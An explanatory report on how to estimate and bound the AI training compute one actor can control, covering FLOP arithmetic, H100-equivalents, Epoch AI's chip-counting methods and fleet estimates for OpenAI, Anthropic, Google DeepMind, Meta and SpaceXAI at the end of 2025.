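# How much training compute a single actor can control, and how to bound it

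## What is being bounded, and the basic calculation

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to produce an AI model. A developer builds a large model by passing data, mostly text, through a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters) and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch. A training run is this whole process, from the first adjustment to the finished model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

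AI has become more capable as compute has grown, and Epoch AI (2026), the research group that produces most of the public data on the subject, calls compute a crucial ingredient in AI progress. Compute also leaves physical traces. AI chips are expensive, few firms make them, and the data centres that hold them use as much electricity as cities. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An outsider who cannot see a company's code or data can still estimate how many chips it has, and therefore how large a training run it could carry out. Laws already impose duties based on whether a model was trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and some proposed international agreements would cap training compute.

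An upper bound on compute only loosely bounds capability, because a developer with better data or algorithms can train a more capable model with the same compute. The European Commission (2025) used compute as a yardstick in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models but conceded that it is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

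### Why the unit is FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a run is a count of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. (Chip makers write the rate as "FLOPS", which invites confusion.)

The number of operations is a better measure of a training run than money, chips or days. Prices fall, chips differ greatly in speed, and a developer can use twice as many chips for half the time, but the number of operations stays the same. Analysts can also estimate it in two separate ways, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out in an early guide and which the European Commission now offers to companies that must estimate their own figures.

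One route starts from the model. Passing one piece of data forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections on the way back takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training data × passes over the data.

For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the calculation.

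The other method estimates training compute from the hardware, using how many chips ran, for how long, and how fast. In *Estimation*, a guide to how it fills its database of models, Epoch AI prefers counting from the model, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips worked. But a bound on what an actor *could* train has to come from the hardware, because nobody can count the parameters of a model that does not exist yet.

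Analysts also differ on what to count as part of a training run. Epoch AI records pretraining, the long first phase, as the main figure and lists later fine-tuning in a separate column. The Commission's count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The difference matters when comparing a model with a legal threshold, but much less when estimating a hardware ceiling, because all these activities use the same stock of chip-hours.

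### The identity

The hardware route is a single multiplication:

**run size (FLOP) = chips in the fleet × share of the fleet assigned to the run × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Peak FLOP/s is the rate on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run turns into useful operations. It falls well short of 100% because chips sit idle while data arrive from memory or other chips. Epoch AI reports that large distributed runs typically reach 30–50% utilisation, and in a separate analysis it found only weak evidence that this share has risen over time.

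ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, is a small-scale example of the calculation. Its developers reported using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI multiplied these figures by 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over ten thousand times as much.

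Suppose the owner of one million Nvidia H100s, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, assigns a tenth of them to one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The total compute depends heavily on which peak rate goes into the formula. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. The 8-bit format halves the storage and doubles the throughput, as NVIDIA (2022) explained when it introduced the chip. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the standard H100, but according to a footnote in a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), such figures assume "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, and the rate is half as high without it. Ordinary training multiplies full, or "dense", matrices, so the calculation should use the dense rate.

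| Peak rate put into the formula | Trillion operations per second per H100 | Run on 100,000 H100s, 90 days, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | about 990 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Two analysts with the same information about the fleet can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of four. Real runs may fall between the top two rows, because the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from layer to layer. The larger count is less than twice as useful to the developer, because an 8-bit operation carries less information than a 16-bit one, although Epoch AI counts them the same.

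### H100-equivalents

Fleets mix chips of many makes and ages. To add them up, analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide the chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. An Amazon Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e.

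H100e measures only rated speed. It leaves out memory, networking and software, which all affect what a fleet delivers in practice. It is also based on peak 8-bit speed, so converting H100e to FLOP for a 16-bit run requires halving the rate. A run that reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of its 8-bit peak. The rate should not be halved for chips with no 8-bit mode, because Epoch AI already enters them at their 16-bit speed.

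### Owned, used, controllable, feasible

The question "How much compute does this company have?" has at least four answers, and a May 2026 deal shows how they differ. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data-centre campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, where its AI division SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) trains the Grok models. SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

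*Owned compute* means chips attributed to the company that bought them, regardless of who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the two campuses held about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, all of which counts as SpaceX's owned compute and none as Anthropic's.

*Used compute* means the chips available to a developer, including idle ones, whether it owns them, rents them or receives them from its parent company. On this measure Anthropic gains the roughly 280,000 H100e of Colossus 1, and about 1.1 million remain for SpaceXAI. The split is approximate because the size of Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is unclear. Adding one company's owned compute to another's used compute can count the same chips twice, as would happen with Colossus 1.

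*Controllable compute* means the chips an actor could redirect to a training run within a stated time, after contracts and other commitments. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement on 90 days' notice. Within a month, SpaceX could therefore redirect at most 1.1 million H100e, and less if it wants to keep serving Grok's users. Within four months, it could redirect all 1.4 million. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic intends to use the capacity mainly for inference, which means running finished models for customers. If the contract lets Anthropic choose the work, it could switch those chips to training quickly, though it would have less capacity for its customers. It could not count on them for a six-month run, because SpaceX might take them back halfway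 through.

The *largest feasible run* is the most FLOP an actor could put into one run, given its controllable compute, utilisation and time. With 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 90 days, Colossus 1 gives Anthropic about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both campuses in full give SpaceX about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both figures assume that every chip can work on the same model at once, which the networks between buildings may not allow.

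Actual training runs are much smaller than the largest ones developers could carry out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Most research compute goes to experiments, and only a minority goes to the run that produces the released model (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A forecast of the next model's training compute can therefore be an order of magnitude below the ceiling on what its developer could use in an emergency, even if both assume the same number of chips.

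### Whose compute?

An actor here is a company, state or group that can direct chips to one purpose with a single decision. The choice of what counts as a single actor can change the compute estimate more than any uncertainty about chip counts.

Google is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could use about 1.6 million. Google's management could in principle move chips from advertising systems to the laboratory, but it would be harder to move those that cloud customers have paid for. The laboratory's current allocation is therefore too low as a ceiling on what Google could use for training, while the company's total is too high as a ceiling on what it could use at short notice.

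An analyst who treats a country as one actor assumes that its government could requisition its companies' chips and pool them, and should state that assumption. Whether a government could do this depends on law and politics. The "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers companies based in China, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that it does not mean government ownership. Companies also appear to own most of the hardware for "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments support in their national interest.

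Developers and their cloud suppliers overlap as well. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own machines, and this may take compute equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI has no operational control over this compute. Since OpenAI cannot switch these chips to training, a bound on its next training run should exclude them, though a study of demand for its products should include them.

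### Estimate, upper bound, verified limit

A central estimate is a value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Forecasters need this kind of number because overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad for their purposes.

An upper bound is a value that the true figure is unlikely to exceed, or cannot exceed if certain facts hold. The top of Epoch AI's interval is the weaker kind, because the model behind it leaves a 5% chance that OpenAI had more. A firmer bound starts from a total that must include the quantity being bounded. For example, SpaceX reported $1.176 billion of AI research spending for 2024. That sum also included salaries, data and work for its social network, so if the accounts are accurate, xAI cannot have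 spent more than that on rented chips for research.

The upper bound on training compute is looser than the bounds on its inputs, because the calculation multiplies them. If OpenAI had put its whole fleet into one 90-day run, the central values (1.74 million H100e, 16-bit, 40% utilisation) would give 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The high values (2.19 million, 8-bit, 50%) would give 1.7 × 10²⁸, about three times as much. The number format contributes a factor of two to that gap, more than the chip count and utilisation together. The higher figure is a cautious bound, since all three inputs are unlikely to be at their high values at once. A regulator deciding which companies to watch will usually accept that caution, because overlooking a company that can cross a threshold is worse than writing to one that cannot.

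Any such bound needs a date. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and OpenAI's fleet grew faster. Even a generous bound set at the end of 2025 may be too low a year later.

A verified limit is a ceiling that an actor has declared and another party has checked, with access to records, sites or the chips themselves. None of the figures above is a verified limit. OpenAI published its own power capacity. The best figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. SpaceX's numbers come from a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, but no outside inspector counted the chips. A treaty inspector cannot rely on a median or a 95th percentile estimated from such sources, because a party that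 meant to break the agreement would also have reason to shape what outsiders can see.

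## Counting the world's AI chips and dividing them among owners

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI starts from the accounts that most chip sellers publish. It divides each maker's revenue by the average price of a chip to get the number sold, converts the chips to H100e, adds up the results for all makers, and splits the total among buyers. Epoch AI describes how it calculates the total in the *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales data, and how it divides that total among buyers in the *Methodology* for its AI Chip Owners data.

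### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia's sales matter most to the count. The company reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates "compute" (mostly chips and servers) from "networking" (the cables and switches that connect them). In the year to January 2025, this revenue was $115.3 billion, including $102.3 billion for compute. Epoch AI treats 95–99% of the compute revenue as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud services.

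Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so Epoch AI infers the mix from what executives tell investors. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its new generation of chips. Epoch AI assumes a price between $33,000 and $42,000 for the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time. Dividing the revenue by that price gives 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the peak rate of an H100, so together they equal 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

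The price is the least certain number in this calculation. Most B200s go into racks of 72, and the price of a rack includes processors, cabling and other parts. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the rack price at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC puts it at $36,000. Epoch AI calls its own range "somewhat unprincipled". A lower assumed price means more chips, so an upper bound should use the lowest plausible price.

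Nvidia has provided one direct check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model's estimates are 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

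The close match on Hopper is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's figure when it chose its prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that in January 2026 the group fixed a coding error, found that its Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's, and raised its assumed prices until the total was almost back to its previous level. The 15% shortfall on Blackwell is a better guide to the model's accuracy. It amounts to 460,000 chips, or more than a million H100e, and the surplus of Hoppers offsets only part of it.

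### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres. Until the end of 2025, Google rented its chips, called TPUs, to cloud customers but apparently delivered none to outside buyers. The number of TPUs therefore could not be estimated by dividing sales revenue by market price, since neither existed.

Epoch AI therefore looks up the supply chain to Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said custom chips made up 65–70% of that, which implies $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives about $12 billion for 2025.

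Epoch AI estimates the price Google pays for a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip (silicon, memory, packaging and assembly). A TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make. Google pays $10,000 if Broadcom keeps 50% of the selling price as gross profit, and about $14,300 if it keeps 65%. The same budget buys 43% more chips at the 50% margin.

The mix of TPU generations also affects estimates of computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its model after experts said that Google switches production to new designs faster than the group had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%.

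Epoch AI also had to make a large correction to its estimate for Amazon. It first put the stock of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at about 2.5 million, based on the size of the data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million. The first estimate was 1.8 times the actual figure, while *AI Chip Sales* gives most of Epoch AI's estimates a 90% interval of about 1.5 times in either direction. The error was roughly 700,000 H100e, which is less than 4% of the world total but about 80% of Amazon's actual Trainium2 fleet.

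For Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts. It estimates about 600,000 of the newer 910C chip and 200,000 of the older 910B for 2025, or 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 450,000 to 620,000. For the 910C, it follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each chip, or about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips in all, possibly because it covered only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI's interval is therefore narrower than the range of these estimates.

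The count omits several smaller product lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but concedes that this judgement rests on limited research and partly on the expectation that it would have heard of a larger competitor. A cautious ceiling on the world total should include the extra 10%.

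### Dividing Nvidia's sales among buyers

Epoch AI can assign TPUs directly to Google and Trainium chips directly to Amazon. Nvidia has many customers and does not name them in its accounts, but it regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest ones. For most of 2025, it said "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of that revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, leaving out Meta, which buys on the same scale but has no cloud business. All five are known as "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre operations.

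Two outside estimates divide the total by company. Bloomberg analysts estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each bought in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
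|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no figure | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's figures are percentages of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming, so Epoch AI divides them by 0.88, the data-centre share of revenue in 2024. Omdia's figures are chip counts, and they add up to far fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold. Epoch AI scales them so that the five companies together account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total chosen to fit Bloomberg's figures. After that scaling, Omdia's figures are independent evidence only about the ratios between companies. Those ratios agree fairly well with Bloomberg's, with Microsoft at 18% in the scaled Omdia figures and 19% in Bloomberg's.

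Epoch AI adjusts the shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's own statements. At their 2024 shares, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would make up 37% of data-centre revenue. If the large cloud providers accounted for 50%, Oracle would have had to buy the other 13%, more than its spending could support. Epoch AI therefore gives Oracle 7–8% and raises Amazon's and Google's shares slightly. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia put all five hyperscalers, now including Meta, at "slightly over 50%", so Epoch AI scales their shares down to a combined 53% for that quarter.

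Capital spending provides a rough check on the individual shares. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was around $200 billion. A 21% share would mean Microsoft spent about $42 billion on Nvidia equipment, or 38% of its capital spending of roughly $110 billion, which is believable for a company building AI data centres. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's part of Meta's budget had shrunk during an AI building boom. But when Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from the companies' budgets, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check is therefore good enough to rule out large errors, but too rough to settle a difference of two or three points. It is even less informative for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

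The last correction is for bulk discounts. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies do, so a hyperscaler with 20% of the revenue gets slightly more than 20% of the chips. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the average price is (1 − *hd*) times the full price, while a hyperscaler pays (1 − *d*) times the full price. A hyperscaler therefore gets

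(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips per dollar as the average price suggests. With *h* at 50%, the result is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount.

This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about shares. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's 7–8% share came to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, so one percentage point was nearly 70,000. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that Amazon's or Google's true share was as low as 5%. If one of them was, the estimate of that share would be off by four points, or about 270,000 H100e, which is nearly as much as Colossus 1.

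Epoch AI uses different methods for two other owners. It estimates SpaceX's chips from the capacity of the Colossus data centres rather than from Nvidia's revenue. For China, it relies mainly on sales of the slower chips Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, such as the H20, plus an estimated 10–20% of sales of the older A100 from before the controls began.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

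Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it that year. It puts the share owned by the five hyperscalers at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google was the largest owner, with 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to TPUs, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million H100e, is nearly the size of OpenAI's entire fleet at the time. The other four hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

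Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest hyperscalers. This figure covers chips bought through official channels and leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The order of two companies can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, all of its large customers probably own more, and their ranking may stay the same. Epoch AI warns readers who compare owners about this.

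Published ownership shares stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison because the data were not final, and its September 2026 release covered compute use instead of ownership. The shares have probably shifted since the end of 2025. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs, and Broadcom expects to supply it with about a gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, which would be about 1.4 million H100e. From 2026, analysts can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU.

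The estimated total has also changed as the models changed. The first release, on 8 January 2026, put it above 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In April, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data recorded that Oracle's Nvidia chips had been counted twice, under Oracle and still under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

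### Testing the method on CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It is publicly traded and has little other business, so its filings describe its fleet in unusual detail. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later.

These disclosures can be used to test estimates of chip counts based on electrical power. Nearly all the chips that CoreWeave added in 2024 were Hoppers. Dividing the added 290 megawatts by the added 197,000 chips gives 1,472 watts per chip, including each chip's share of server and network power. Epoch AI separately estimated 1,454 watts from server specifications. An analyst who knew only the added power and the specifications would have estimated 199,000 new chips, about 1% too many.

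That case was easy because nearly all the chips were of one type. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power, which reached 850 megawatts, but not its chip count. Epoch AI assumed that the company bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China and put them into service after a delay that shrank from three months to about five weeks. It estimated 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 758,000 to 805,000 H100e. Including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed would bring the total to about 852,000 H100e.

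Epoch AI compared CoreWeave's installed fleet with its revenue. If Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and customers use 80% of the capacity, the fleet should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed rents. If rents were 20% lower, the same revenue would imply a fleet a quarter larger.

A second comparison used Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas where OpenAI rents Blackwell chips from Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 864 H100e per megawatt. That ratio gives 734,000 H100e for CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, which Epoch AI considers consistent with its estimate, although it is below the interval. But the ratio is too high for over 40% of CoreWeave's capacity, which dated from before 2025 and ran mostly Hoppers, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. Applying the ratio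 only to the 490 megawatts added in 2025 and counting the older chips separately gives about 670,000 H100e, 14% below Epoch AI's figure. An error of around 15% therefore seems more realistic than the interval's 3%, even for a company that publishes its power capacity.

The CoreWeave comparison also tests only part of the method, because Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's fleet from power rather than from a share of Nvidia's revenue. No hyperscaler has published a full chip count to check the revenue shares against. The closest substitute is Meta's statement in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. That would have been about 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper sales, close to the 11% share Epoch AI assigned to Meta, but Meta never confirmed that it bought them.

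### Where the count is weak

Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or about 3 million H100e, has no named owner in Epoch AI's data. Dozens of neoclouds probably hold much of it, along with government-backed projects, research laboratories and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 hold less than about 850,000 H100e, and about 2 million of the 3 million belong to owners not named in public data.

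This hardly affects a bound on the largest actor, because Google alone owns more than the whole remainder. It matters more for a bound on an actor that nobody is watching. The only firm ceiling these figures give for such an actor is the entire remainder of 3 million H100e, well above OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. No single buyer is likely to own more than a fraction of the remainder, however.

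Ownership can be unclear. Technology companies increasingly share the cost of data centres with investors through joint ventures or special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold a particular asset and its debts. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have a similar arrangement. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to the company that seems to control them. This works better than legal title for estimating training capacity, but careful analysts could still assign the same building to different owners.

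Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use, so its total is somewhat too high. The effect is probably small, since chips last for several years and most of the stock is recent. The total also excludes unsold inventory, which has the opposite effect. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. Delivered chips also take time to install, and Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025.

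Nearly all of these figures come from one research group, and no other public count is as broad. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists individual Nvidia systems using company statements, filings and supercomputer rankings. By July 2026 it had found 460,904 Hoppers in operation, about one-ninth of the number Nvidia says it shipped outside China. This count is a useful minimum, but it misses most private fleets and so cannot be used to confirm or refute Epoch AI's total. Commercial research firms also produce estimates, such as Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026), which covers shipments, prices and capital spending. Epoch AI relies on the part of this research that firms make public, so a comparison with the full commercial data would be the most direct independent check available.

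## From chips owned to chips a developer can use

Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much compute most leading AI developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get only part of their parent companies' fleets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore estimates the compute available to each developer separately. It covers five American developers and, so far, no Chinese ones.

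### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity year by year: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into a number of chips, an analyst has to decide what the gigawatts measure and which chips they power.

The 1.9 GW could be IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or facility power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. Facility power is usually 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. At a ratio of 1.4, a 1.9 GW facility would have only 1.36 GW for its computers. Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI meant IT power at 90%, partly because technology companies usually quote it and partly because facility power would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. The facility power reading can only lower the estimate, so an analyst who needs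 an upper bound can assume IT power. After further allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, the central estimate is 1.95 GW of IT power.

OpenAI has not published its chip mix. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China a few months earlier. A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and one with GB200s, a Blackwell model, draws 1,833. Networking and other equipment add about 14%, for totals of 1,453 and 2,090 watts per chip. CoreWeave's filings support the H100 figure.

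A GB200 does 2.53 times as much computing as an H100 for 1.44 times the power. The mix therefore matters a great deal:

| What the 1,950 megawatts power | H100e per megawatt | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Only H100s | 690 | 1.34 million H100e |
| 1.48 Hoppers for each Blackwell | 945 | 1.84 million H100e |
| Only GB200s | 1,210 | 2.36 million H100e |

The middle row uses a simplified version of the chip mix Epoch AI infers for OpenAI at the end of 2025. This version leaves out the older, less efficient A100s, which is one reason the full calculation gives a lower figure of 1.74 million H100e. The change in the mix also explains why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use. The 0.6 GW it had at the end of 2024 powered about 640 H100e per megawatt, while the 1.3 GW it added in 2025 powered more than 1,000 per megawatt.

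### A check from OpenAI's cloud bill

A second estimate starts from money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI works out how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year and divides by the price of renting an H100e for a year:

**H100e rented = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

The result for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. It depends on the rental price, as a simplified calculation shows. If spending grew at a steady rate, a bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 implies that spending reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by December. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, that pays for 1.74 million H100e, the same as the power estimate. At $1.30 it pays for 2.1 million, and at $2 for 1.4 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis found rents of $1.30 to $1.60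 per H100e-hour for three-year contracts in August 2025.

The two estimates use different inputs, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI said in its newsletter that it read OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because this agreed with the spending estimate, so that agreement cannot fully confirm the reading. The estimates agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, although their intervals overlap.

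Nvidia's annual report offers weak outside support for the 1.74 million figure. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying from cloud companies. 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the more than 13 million Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. American companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming a large customer, but Nvidia's wording does not show whether OpenAI passed it.

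### Anthropic, where power and spending disagreed

The estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from the 1.4 GW figure in OpenAI's memo to its investors. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply around 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which supply around 980. The total is 1.19 million H100e.

Measured by power, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic might have expanded late in the year or paid less per chip.

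Anthropic's S-1, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, supports the first explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $7.3 billion for the full year, which leaves about $5 billion for the second half. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was reportedly around $3 billion, an annual rate of $12 billion. At $1.30 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, this would pay for 0.9 to 1.05 million H100e, which is inside the interval but below the central estimate. An average price of $1.15 would match the central estimate, and is believable for a company that relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips.

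Anthropic's data centres give a minimum for the compute it can use. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 more probably serves Anthropic too.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
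|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Google's fleet and a guessed share of it |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | A competitor's memo, spending, known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Meta's fleet and a guessed share of it |
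| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | SpaceX's statements about Colossus |

SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest, and it is probably too narrow. The data's documentation gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000 and a top value of 787,000, because there is a one-in-three chance that part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running by the end of December.

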